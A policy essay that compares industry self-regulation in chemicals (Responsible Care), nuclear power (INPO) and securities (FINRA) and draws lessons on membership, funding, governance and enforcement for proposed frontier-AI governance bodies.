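The best evidence in favour of Responsible Care concerns accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years as their pollution research, and again allowed for companies' reasons for joining. This time the programme did well. Members had significantly fewer accidents than they would have had outside it. The accidents were serious ones, which killed at least one person or put three in hospital, according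 to the authors' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*

The same programme could prevent accidents without reducing pollution because companies had more reason to act on its safety advice. An explosion can kill a company's own workers and stop its production, while the people who live nearby bear much of the harm from routine emissions. Accidents had also ruined the industry's reputation.

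The advantage didn't last. Li and colleagues found no significant difference between members and non-members from 1995 to 2010. They suggest that the programme may have worked mainly for its earliest members, or that other companies may have caught up.

Certification did not restore the advantage. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, the published version of Li, Khanna and Vidovic's study, examined 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. In their draft, they had suggested that companies were already following the safety rules out of self-interest, which would have left auditors with little to improve. This could explain the result for accidents, but not why certification also failed to reduce pollution, where members had been doing badly.

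### The association's case

The association defended the programme when Lenox presented follow-up research in 2002. Its spokesman, Yosie, told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included outside verification. He added that the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind. The new rules were a real reform, but neither they nor the summit's praise countered the finding that members had not cut pollution faster than other companies.

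The association's more recent figures have a similar weakness, because they don't show that the programme caused the improvements. The association reported that certain emissions and the rate of recordable injuries and illnesses had fallen among members in 2023, according to 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*. Emissions also fell steeply in the 1990s, when members were improving no faster than other companies. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

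King is more optimistic than his first study suggests. In a 2005 article with Lenox and Ann Terlaak, he found that participants had become more likely to use environmental management systems, which were reducing the toxic waste they generated. Certification became compulsory that same year, so the article can't show what compulsory certification achieved.

He also reports that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears about chemical production. This fits Barnett and King's share-price findings and helps explain why companies kept paying for the programme. Responsible Care has lasted more than three decades without good evidence that it reduced pollution, so its survival shows only that members found it useful.

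## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and peer inspection

Responsible Care's auditors check only whether a chemical company has a system for managing safety. Inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the American nuclear utilities' own safety body, spend two weeks inside a power station, watch its staff at work and grade the plant. INPO membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

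### Founded after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, said that obeying government rules was not enough and that the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence".

The utilities had started planning INPO before the inquiry reported in October 1979. INPO's directors later told the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that the need for such a body became clear to them in April and May that year, according to an NRC transcript. In September, Loftness (1979), of the utilities' joint research institute, sent the NRC a draft plan. INPO opened in December.

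The utilities acted because they feared each other's mistakes. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), writes that before the accident each nuclear utility behaved like an "island unto itself", and that the industry united partly against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". Both passages appear in *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the 2011 report by the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The utilities shared a reputation, as Barnett and King found chemical companies did, but they had more at stake because the government could close a nuclear plant.

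INPO's governance looks much like the Frontier Model Forum's. Its directors are senior executives of the member utilities, mostly chief executives, and each member pays according to how many reactors it owns. But INPO has far more money than the Forum, which took in $3 million in 2025. INPO began with $11 million a year, according to Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, and had $99 million in 2010, when it employed about 400 people at salaries that matched the industry's.

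### From the site visit to the insurance bill

Around 2010 INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. *Changing Business as Usual* describes an inspection that took five or six weeks:

1. The plant sends data in advance, and the inspectors spend two weeks analysing it.
2. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks on site. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest are peers borrowed for this one visit, who cannot come from the utility under inspection.
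3. The team takes a week to review its findings and write a report, and perhaps another to go through it with INPO's president.
4. The plant sets out what it will do about each problem. INPO follows weak plants more closely and can arrange help from other stations.
5. INPO posts any lessons for the rest of the industry on a private website, without naming the plant.

On site, the inspectors watch operators handle simulator exercises and, where possible, see the reactor start up or shut down. They also look at maintenance, engineering, training and how the plant responds to its mistakes. INPO avoids checklists because it doesn't want plants to merely tick boxes.

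Peer inspectors know where a plant's problems are likely to be, and they take good ideas back to their own plants. They also have a conflict of interest, since an inspector who is hard on another utility may later have its employees inspect his own plant. The permanent staff reduce this risk, although the utilities pay their salaries too.

INPO then grades the site from 1, the best, to 5:

| Grade | Share of sites around 2010 | Consequence |
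|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | Congratulations at an industry dinner |
| 2 | 40–50% | No announcement at the dinner |
| 3 or 4 | 10–15% | For a 4, the chief executive must explain the problems to the others |
| 5 | None since the late 1980s | Shutdown |

At a conference each year, usually in November, INPO's president takes the chief executives of the 26 utilities into a private room and reveals the grade of every site. The grades come from people who have spent two weeks inside the plant, whereas Responsible Care's closed meetings relied on self-reports. One utility executive told Claims Journal (2010) that when INPO's chief executive calls, "you call him back immediately".

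A poor grade also costs money. The utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which they jointly own. NEIL's staff can look at the grades in INPO's office, and NEIL charges the best plants lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have to tell NEIL promptly and show that it had arranged equivalent oversight. No utility had left INPO by 2011, and NEIL's board would probably have discussed cancelling the cover of any that tried.

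This makes it much harder to escape punishment by resigning. In the earlier example, a firm would pay a fine of 6 if leaving also put insurance worth 20 at risk.

A separate insurance pool, American Nuclear Insurers, covers harm to the public. It inspects plants itself and can add a surcharge to a plant's premium. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), those surcharges correlate with NRC reports and with a safety index from INPO. This is some evidence that INPO measures something real, though all three groups of inspectors could miss the same problems.

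### Peach Bottom: good warnings and a slow response

INPO's best-known success, at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, also shows what INPO could not do alone. Zack Pate, its president, detailed the case's history in a letter of 11 January 1988 to a director of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. Austin, an executive at the utility, passed the letter on to the NRC (Austin 1988).

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear evidence that the plant's performance was declining. They told the chief executive that managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work. INPO returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". According to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, the inspectors found 431 shortfalls on that visit, 141 of them in staff performance.

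The company's managers were defensive, so Pate sent another letter, INPO made a follow-up visit, and Pate met privately with the top two executives. The NRC was also worried. It fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for a series of operator errors, and the NRC chairman met the company's chief executive that November. INPO found some improvement at its next inspection and raised the grade to 4.

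On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, wrote that the NRC acted after it received and confirmed information that month about operators who slept or left the control area unattended. Pate wrote in his letter that the whistleblowers were General Electric engineers whom the utility had hired to make the operators more professional. They had first complained to the utility's managers, without success. These accounts from the time differ from *Changing Business as Usual*, which says that INPO's concerns prompted the order.

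INPO had diagnosed a bad culture more than two years before the shutdown and had given the plant a 5, its worst grade, 15 months before. But it hadn't discovered the sleeping or got the plant closed. A 5 evidently did not trigger a shutdown in those days.

INPO had much more influence once the company needed the NRC's permission to restart. At the chief executive's request, it formed a five-person industry panel to advise on the recovery. The company sent its plan to the NRC in August without properly consulting the panel. Pate then told a committee of the company's board that the plan might satisfy the NRC but wouldn't last, because head office had not changed. When INPO inspected again in September, it gave the plant another 5. The chief executive asked the inspectors, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

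INPO also asked to see the company's internal investigation into the sleeping. The company refused at first, but let one INPO manager read the files after Pate insisted. The files contained allegations that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights there.

In his letter of January 1988, Pate blamed head office. He wrote that the company had removed operators and plant managers but had apparently held no one in the corporate organisation to account. He also asked the company to send copies of the letter to the insurer NEIL, to the plant's co-owners and to the NRC's chairman. INPO was seeking help from parties with power it lacked. The insurer could raise the price of cover, the co-owners were losing money, and the NRC could keep the plant shut.

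The utility told the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues", but accepted full responsibility. It had already hired 29 outsiders for its nuclear organisation. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs, and other utilities learned to take INPO seriously. The NRC voted in April 1989 to let the plant restart. The Los Angeles Times article *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the company's costs from the shutdown at about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the NRC's history.

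### Did INPO make plants safer?

American nuclear plants have improved a great deal since 1979. *Changing Business as Usual* reports far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in collective radiation accident rates since the 1980s. The United States also hasn't had another accident like Three Mile Island, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because serious accidents are so rare. Even if the country had a 2% chance of one each year, it would have a 39% chance of going 47 years without any.

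Modelling research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns at nuclear plants and more time at full output, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). Such a model depends on assumptions about how plants would have performed without INPO, which are hard to test because no group of American nuclear utilities stayed out.

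INPO probably helped, but nobody can say how much, because other things also changed after 1979. The Kemeny Commission called for strict government standards as well as a private body. Operators gained experience, and the insurers and the industry's research institute were also at work. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, said that the utilities' own teams "deserve the bulk of the credit".

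Safety measures also paid for themselves more often in nuclear power than in most industries. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A utility that avoids one by following INPO's advice saves that money, so the advice is easier to accept than a rule that only adds costs.

### What the public doesn't see

INPO keeps its reports and grades from the public. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an investigation by Congress's audit agency, found that the NRC, the industry's regulator, had also withheld some safety information from the public. In about 12 cases over two years, it decided against issuing a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities. The NRC was publishing about 90 notices a year at the time. In one of these cases, several plants had problems with the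 same type of relief valve, and the public didn't learn that other plants might be affected. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had sent a warning.

GAO found no evidence that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, though in 1982 the NRC had reduced one type of inspection because INPO did similar work. NRC inspectors had to read INPO's reports at the plant but could not take them away.

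Public Citizen, a campaign group opposed to nuclear power, later obtained confidential INPO reports from 1992 and 1993 and compared them with the NRC's public assessments. The group said the NRC had noted fewer than half of the problems in INPO's reports, including only 13 of 35 in training and qualifications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. The NRC replied that INPO looks at more than safety and would therefore list more problems. That is a plausible reason for the NRC to leave out a rusty component, but a less plausible one for leaving out problems with operators' training. The newspaper could not confirm that the reports were authentic.

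The argument for secrecy is that people are more honest when their words won't end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. A shift supervisor may tell a colleague from another plant about a near miss that he would hide from a reporter, and a chief executive can admit to 25 others that he needs help. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists confidentiality among the reasons the institute works, along with tough language, numerical grades and pressure from the industry.

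I find this convincing for interviews and detailed reports, but less so for the grades. A supervisor's remarks would stay private even if INPO published a single number for each plant some years later. Utilities might lobby harder over their grades if the public could see them, which is a real drawback. But without published grades, outsiders can't tell whether INPO has become more lenient, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. Pate's letter on Peach Bottom was marked private and confidential. Outsiders can check his account, and correct later ones, only because a copy ended up in the NRC's files.

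### Why offshore drilling was different

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started a vast oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The presidential commission that investigated it recommended an industry safety institute modelled partly on INPO, with its own inspectors, experts on loan from companies and audit scores that would go to boards and insurers. The commission wanted this institute to supplement a stronger public regulator.

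The commission insisted that the institute stay separate from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main lobbying association. API also wrote safety standards, which the government often adopted as regulations. Industry officials told the commission that these standards were increasingly set at the "lowest common denominator", a level almost any operator could meet. API had also resisted a rule that would have required every company to have a complete safety management system.

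API objected that one accident should not cast doubt on the whole industry and said it was already developing a safety programme for deepwater drilling, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. In 2011 API set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation, an arrangement the commission had warned against.

Oil companies moved faster on cleaning up spills. In July 2010 four of the largest announced the Marine Well Containment Company and committed $1 billion to equipment that could cap a leaking well, but none of it paid for inspections. A company can pay for shared equipment without letting a competitor's engineers criticise how it drills. The commission also worried that the funding would stop, because after the Exxon Valdez disaster of 1989 the industry had promised to fund research on spill response and soon forgot the promise.

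Copying INPO in offshore drilling would have been difficult even if everyone had wanted it to work. Nuclear inspectors visit fixed sites with one of a few familiar designs, while drilling rigs move between different kinds of rock and use new technology that companies want to hide from competitors. Contractors also do much of the work. Oil executives wanted assurance that joint safety work would not expose them to antitrust claims. But the government controls the seabed, so it could have made membership in a similar body a condition of drilling there.

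### The conditions behind INPO

Most American utilities had regional monopolies in 1979, so a utility lost few customers by helping its neighbour run a better plant. That has partly changed. Wolak and Taylor credit INPO with strong monitoring and incentives, but argue that changes in the industry's structure have created new conflicts between public safety and companies' finances.

The utilities also share liability. Reddy explains that under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, every reactor operator must help pay for damage from a major accident beyond what private insurance covers. If that excess came to $5 billion and were split equally among 100 reactors, the owner of each would pay $50 million, wherever the accident happened. This gives utilities a good reason to watch each other. By itself, it could also make a utility more careless, since others would pay most of the bill, so shared liability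 works best with inspections.

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw lessons from nuclear power and aviation for bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. They argue that voluntary initiatives can do important work in AI because these initiatives can use developers' own expertise and resources. But expertise was not enough at Peach Bottom, where INPO's inspectors understood what was wrong in 1984 and the company changed its leadership only after the NRC had closed the plant.

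INPO now faces companies that don't yet share its members' reasons for joining. Dozens of new companies hope to build reactors in the United States, many with unfamiliar designs. Of the nine in a federal pilot programme, only Natura Resources belonged to INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers in April 2026, according to Camacho. Another, Oklo, hoped to join that year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Most of these companies have no plant to lose and no insurance to renew, so INPO has little to threaten them with. But an accident at one of them could still turn the public against the established utilities.

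The NRC plans to inspect power plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, and he says INPO's inspection process is far more intrusive than the NRC's. But utilities listen to INPO partly because the NRC can close their plants, so weakening the NRC could eventually reduce INPO's influence.

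## FINRA, compulsory membership under government supervision

American law requires virtually every firm that trades securities for customers to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). A firm that left would have to close its brokerage business, whereas a utility that resigned from INPO would put its insurance at risk. FINRA works under a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and is reportedly the model for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

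### What FINRA does

FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and the 630,000 people registered to work for them. It runs the exams that people must pass to sell securities, writes rules on how firms treat customers, inspects firms and punishes those that break the rules. According to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026), it carried out 970 risk-based examinations of members in 2025, or about three for every ten firms. It also worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations prompted by a specific concern.

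That year FINRA barred 187 people from the industry, suspended 235, suspended four firms and expelled one. It passed another 1,729 cases to the SEC, other regulators or the police. Expulsion is rare, but in June 2026 FINRA expelled a New York firm whose founders had allegedly traded excessively in customers' accounts to generate income for themselves, as Perera (2026) reported in *FINRA Expels NY Firm, Bars Founders Over Churning Scheme*.

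### Why a broker cannot leave

American brokers have regulated each other since the 1790s, but for a long time they could choose whether to join an exchange and accept its rules. Many dealers traded "over the counter", outside any exchange. The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed private associations to regulate this trade, and the dealers organised the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) the next year. NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm in 2007 to form FINRA.

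Dealers could stay outside NASD, FINRA's predecessor, until Congress made membership compulsory in 1983, according to *FINRA Under Fire*, an article by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. FINRA is now the only registered association of its kind, so a broker can't move to a more lenient one.

The SEC supervises how FINRA uses this power. To change a rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment and decides whether to approve it. In November 1996, NASD proposed new rules on handling customers' orders, and the SEC (1997) partly approved them less than two months later. The SEC can also add to FINRA's rules or delete them on its own initiative.

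A disciplinary case can pass through four stages:

1. A three-member FINRA panel hears the charges.
2. The accused can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which usually suspends the penalty until the council decides.
3. The SEC can uphold, change or cancel the penalty. An appeal to the SEC doesn't suspend the penalty unless the SEC orders it.
4. A federal appeals court can review the SEC's decision.

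The stages can take almost ten years, as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina recounted in *Black v. SEC* (2026). FINRA brought charges against Frank Black and his small brokerage in September 2015. Its panel fined them $243,000 and barred Black for life. The council cut the fines to $146,000 but kept the bar, and Black appealed to the SEC in May 2019. More than four and a half years later, the SEC lifted the bar, partly because FINRA had been late to hand over notes that mattered to the defence. It also reduced the fines to $73,500 and sent some of the charges back to FINRA, which dropped them in June 2025.

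Black's case shows that the SEC does overrule FINRA. But he remained barred while his appeal was pending, so the right to appeal protected him much less than it appears to.

### Public seats and members' money

FINRA's board has 22 seats: 11 for public members, ten for the industry and one for its chief executive. The industry members therefore need two other votes to pass anything, while the public members need only one. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors: three from small firms, one from medium-sized firms and three from large ones. This stops the largest firms from taking every industry seat.

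Public governors must have no material business relationship with a broker. Some have worked in the industry, including former executives of Morgan Stanley and Piper Sandler, and two used to run the SEC division that oversees trading. That experience is useful, but it makes the board less independent than the number of public seats suggests. The board, not the public or the government, appoints these governors from candidates put forward by its own nominating committee.

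FINRA's income in 2025, before investment returns, was:

| Source | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Regulatory fees from members, after rebates | 990.9 |
| Charges for services such as exams and registration | 386.5 |
| Work under contract, mainly for other regulators | 285.6 |
| Fines and other income | 77.6 |
| Total | 1,740.6 |

A regulator that keeps the fines it collects has a reason to impose more of them. FINRA limits this temptation by spending fine money only on particular purposes, such as investor education, and only with its board's approval. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* puts the year's fines at $74.2 million, about 4% of FINRA's income, so it could cover most of its costs without them.

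FINRA's dependence on members' fees could tempt it to be lenient. But members can't withhold the fees without leaving the business, and the SEC reviews any change to them. FINRA aims to break even over time, and after collecting more than it expected, it approved $150 million in rebates to members, which counted against its 2025 revenue and came to about twice what it fined them.

### The missing eighths

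In the early 1990s, NASD owned the Nasdaq stock market and was also its main regulator. American share prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. Dealers on Nasdaq, called market makers, each displayed a price at which they would buy a share and a higher price at which they would sell it. The gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price on display, called the inside spread, is a cost to investors, who buy at the higher price and sell at the lower one.

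If dealers choose prices freely, odd eighths such as $20 1/8 and $20 3/8 should be about as common as even eighths such as $20 1/4 and $20 1/2. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) looked at 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks and found almost no odd eighths in 70 of them, including Apple. Neither trading volume nor the other factors they tested could explain this.

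To see why it matters, take three dealers in the same stock. The prices come from an example in the SEC (1996) report on Nasdaq:

| Dealer | Buys at | Sells at |
|---|---|---|
| A | $20.00 | $20.75 |
| B | $20.25 | $21.00 |
| C | $20.50 | $21.25 |

An investor can buy from A at $20.75 and sell to C at $20.50, so the inside spread is 25 cents. If A were willing to sell at $20 5/8 ($20.625) and displayed that price, the spread would halve to 12.5 cents, and someone buying 1,000 shares would save $125. But five-eighths is an odd eighth, and if everyone avoids odd eighths, the spread can't fall below 25 cents unless the best buying and selling prices are the same, however many dealers compete.

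A dealer had little reason to offer a better price than the others. Brokers with a customer's order usually filled it themselves at the best displayed price, even if another dealer was displaying it. A dealer that improved its price could therefore reduce every dealer's profit, including its own, without attracting many more orders.

Some economists thought this arrangement explained the missing eighths without collusion. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, by Paul Godek, attributed them to "preference trading", in which brokers send orders to a chosen dealer regardless of who quotes the best price. Benston (2020), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, objected that Christie and Schultz had inferred collusion because they couldn't find another explanation.

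Newspapers reported the study on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) shows that on the 27th, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began using many more odd eighths, and the average spread in those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. The timing is hard to square with an innocent explanation, because the economics of trading these shares can't have changed that much overnight, whereas the risk of attracting investigators had increased.

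### What NASD knew

SEC staff took testimony from traders and reviewed thousands of hours of their recorded phone calls. They found that senior traders had taught junior ones that avoiding odd eighths was the "professional" way to trade. Dealers who narrowed a spread could expect complaints by telephone, and some competitors refused to trade with them. The Justice Department found no sign that the dealers had explicitly agreed "in a smoke-filled room", but it sued several of them for price fixing.

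The SEC's most serious findings concerned NASD itself. In June 1990 its trading committee discussed the practice, which one member called an "ethic", and decided it was a matter for a traders' association. In 1992 a senior NASD executive wrote a memo about the missing eighths and the pressure on dealers who offered better prices, and recommended protecting those dealers from harassment. The memo went to NASD's top management, which did not investigate.

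When the academic study came out, NASD publicly denied the problem and paid for research to discredit the findings. It sometimes ran preliminary tests to see the likely results before hiring an outside economist. One contract let NASD block publication for $1,000.

NASD's structure helps explain this behaviour. Member firms always had a majority on its board, and market makers dominated the committees that mattered to them. Local committees of members decided whether NASD's staff could bring a disciplinary case, and then judged the case themselves. NASD pursued small firms whose rapid automatic trades annoyed the market makers, but was lax when market makers refused to honour their displayed prices. A trader had to complain about such a refusal in writing, might wait months for a result, and didn't get the trade even if the complaint succeeded.

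Owning Nasdaq gave NASD another conflict of interest. NASD treated wide spreads as a commercial problem, worrying mainly that they might lead companies to move their shares to the New York Stock Exchange.

The SEC censured NASD on 8 August 1996. NASD neither admitted nor denied the findings, but committed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and surveillance, in place of a fine. Some of the reforms had begun before the settlement, and the SEC (1996) ordered others. Together they required NASD to:

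- give non-industry members a majority on its main board, and put regulation and the running of Nasdaq in separate subsidiaries
- protect its staff from members' commercial interests, and end the committees' power to block a case
- use professional hearing officers to run disciplinary hearings, although industry representatives kept a majority on each panel
- adopt objective standards for admitting members
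- keep an accurate record of every order from start to finish, and prohibit dealers from coordinating prices or punishing competitors
- set up an internal audit office that reported to the board.

Government supervision had not prevented the failure. The SEC acknowledged that it shared responsibility for overseeing the market, and it began its formal inquiry only after two academics had published their suspicions. Supervision was much more useful afterwards, when the SEC could demand the recordings and force NASD to change. No outsider would have had those powers over a purely private body.

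### Missed frauds and weaker enforcement

Compulsory membership puts every firm under FINRA's oversight, but FINRA can still miss what a firm is doing. Neither FINRA nor the SEC detected Bernard Madoff's enormous investment fraud before he confessed in December 2008, although his brokerage was a FINRA member and he had once been chairman of Nasdaq. He ran the fraud through his investment advice business, over which FINRA had no authority. This partly excuses FINRA, but it also shows the risk of regulating only one of a company's activities. Allen Stanford sold fraudulent certificates of deposit through another member firm until the SEC charged him in February 2009.

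FINRA also finds some failures late. In November 2026 it fined a fast-growing brokerage $4.2 million for approving more than 120,000 accounts without properly checking who the customers were. More than 50 customers had sent a photograph of a landscape instead of identification, according to A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million For Anti-Money Laundering, Identity Theft Prevention* (2026). The firm allegedly lacked an adequate programme against identity theft from January 2020 to February 2023. It neither admitted nor denied the findings.

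FINRA's disciplinary cases fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, according to figures compiled by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) presented the drop as part of a wider retreat from regulation under President Trump. Fewer cases could also mean that firms were behaving better, and the count alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

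### Alpine and the limits of private power

FINRA investigates, prosecutes and judges its members, but voters have no say in who runs it and the president cannot dismiss its officers. Alpine Securities, a brokerage, has argued for years that this arrangement is unconstitutional.

The dispute began in 2019, when FINRA accused Alpine of misusing customers' assets and charging unreasonable fees. In March 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine's expulsion and more than $2.3 million in restitution. Alpine appealed within FINRA and sued that October. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that, while the internal appeal was pending, FINRA concluded that Alpine had committed more than 35,000 violations of an order to stop its misconduct, by charging over $4 million in unreasonable fees. In April 2023 FINRA began a faster procedure to expel the firm.

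Alpine's lawyers argued that if FINRA is private, Congress has given a private company too much government power, and if it is part of the government, its officials should be appointed and supervised like other federal officials.

In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington accepted part of the first argument, ruling that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains, expulsion from FINRA amounts to expulsion from the industry. A later reversal by the SEC can't do much for a firm that has already had to close. The court did not decide the larger questions. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025, and FINRA changed its rules so that the SEC reviews such expulsions before they take effect.

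Alpine lost most of the rest of its case on 23 April 2026. Judge Beryl Howell held that FINRA was private and sufficiently subordinate to the SEC. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reported that she rejected seven of Alpine's eight claims and ruled that the other, about the right to a jury trial, belonged in an appeals court. Alpine said it would appeal.

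Howell's reasoning depends on the SEC's power to correct FINRA's mistakes. Dochtor Kennedy, who represents brokers in similar cases, told Financial Planning in *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* that the SEC's review is "symbolic at best" because it relies on the evidence FINRA collected. The reversal in Black's case suggests that this goes too far, though Kennedy has a point that whoever builds the record greatly influences the result.

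Other challenges could still succeed. In March 2026 another appeals court dismissed a case against FINRA because the plaintiff, Eric Smith, had raised his arguments too late, but it suggested that he might otherwise have been entitled to a jury. One judge pointed out that FINRA defends its methods by citing a long tradition of voluntary self-regulation, although membership has been compulsory for brokers since 1983. In October a penalised broker asked the Supreme Court to consider whether FINRA can impose fines through its own hearings (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

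### How the proposed AI body differs

The plan for the Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026, lacks most of what makes FINRA powerful:

| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compulsion | Brokers must join | None |
| Supervision | The SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | None |
| Members | About 3,200 firms | Three founders, with wider membership undecided |
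| Expulsion | Ends a firm's brokerage business, subject to SEC review | No power reported, and a developer could keep selling its models |

The first two features depend on each other. Judge Howell accepted FINRA's power over brokers because the SEC can overrule it, and the appeals court objected only where FINRA could put a firm out of business before the SEC reviewed the decision. If Congress required AI developers to join a private body, it would almost certainly need to give a public agency similar control. The founders' plan avoids this constitutional problem, but only because the Authority would have little power over its members.

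The Treasury secretary reportedly considered making an AI regulator report to the SEC. This would solve the legal problem more easily than the practical one, because the SEC's expertise is in markets. If the SEC can't judge whether a model is dangerous, it would have to rely on the regulator it was supposed to supervise.

Having only three members makes impartial discipline difficult, a problem FINRA doesn't face. If one of the three founders hid a serious incident, the other two would have to decide its punishment. They could win customers by forcing it to withdraw a model, or they might be lenient in case they are accused next year. FINRA can choose panel members from thousands of firms, many of which don't compete with the accused. It can also afford to expel a member, because the average firm provides only about 0.03% of its regulatory fees.

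A large membership is not enough, though. Nasdaq had 512 market-making firms at the end of 1995, and its dealers had kept up the odd-eighths convention for years without a written rule. Three AI developers could much more easily reach an unspoken understanding, such as not publishing a certain kind of embarrassing test result. Christie and Schultz caught the Nasdaq dealers because public prices let them compare Nasdaq with the New York Stock Exchange. If the Authority keeps its members' test results confidential, outsiders can't make that kind of comparison.

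The founders could copy several of NASD's reforms without waiting for a law. They could give outsiders a majority on the board, let staff open a case without members' permission, and use professional judges. Because the body would have so few members, they should go further than NASD and keep company representatives off disciplinary panels altogether.

FINRA's slow appeals process would be harder to adapt to AI. The SEC's decision in Black's case came more than eight years after FINRA brought the charges, but AI companies replace their leading models within months. To stop a dangerous release, an AI regulator would have to act within days. FINRA's own fast procedure met objections in court because it could expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. A compulsory AI body would therefore need a public supervisor able to review its decisions just as quickly as it made them.

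## Membership, money, votes and antitrust law compared

The table sets the nine cases against the five questions that apply to any industry safety body.

| Case | Who may join? | Who pays? | Who decides? | What does a breach cost? | Who stands behind it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | Companies, non-profits, universities, media | Companies and foundations | Board split equally between companies and non-profits | Embarrassment | Nobody |
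| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier developers with a safety record | Members | One director per member | No stated penalty | Nobody |
| Standards Authority (planned) | Undecided | Probably the founders | Undecided | No penalty reported | Nobody |
| Company pledges | Companies that choose to sign | Each company, for its own work | Each company | Criticism | State or EU law, for a few promises |
| GIFCT | Technology companies that meet its criteria | Members and outside donors | Three founders and two elected members | At most, loss of the shared database | Informal government pressure |
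| Do Not Track group | W3C members and invited experts | Mostly W3C members | Chairs, after seeking consensus | Nothing | Regulators' pressure, but no law |
| Responsible Care | Members of the chemical association, which must take part | Members | Chemical executives | Expulsion, rarely a real threat | No supervisor |
| INPO | Nuclear utilities | Members, by number of reactors | Utility executives | A bad grade and dearer insurance | The NRC, which can close a plant |
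| FINRA | Brokers, who must join | Members | Board with 11 public seats out of 22 | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | The SEC |

Only INPO and FINRA can impose severe consequences for a breach, and both work alongside a regulator that can stop a member from operating. The founders of a private body can't create a regulator to back it, but they can choose its entry rules, dues and voting rules when they set it up.

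### Who may join

An entry test based on capability admits the companies whose models could do the most harm, but it shuts out smaller developers, companies that only use AI, and critics. In a private body, the people who judge whether an applicant is capable enough are usually its competitors.

Lawmakers can define frontier models by computing power, which a developer can calculate without relying on a competitor's opinion. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, sets the threshold at more than 10²⁶ training operations, including any later training that the developer adds, according to the text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026). But computing power doesn't measure danger. Distillation, or copying a stronger model through its outputs, needs far less computing power, so a dangerous copy could fall below the threshold.

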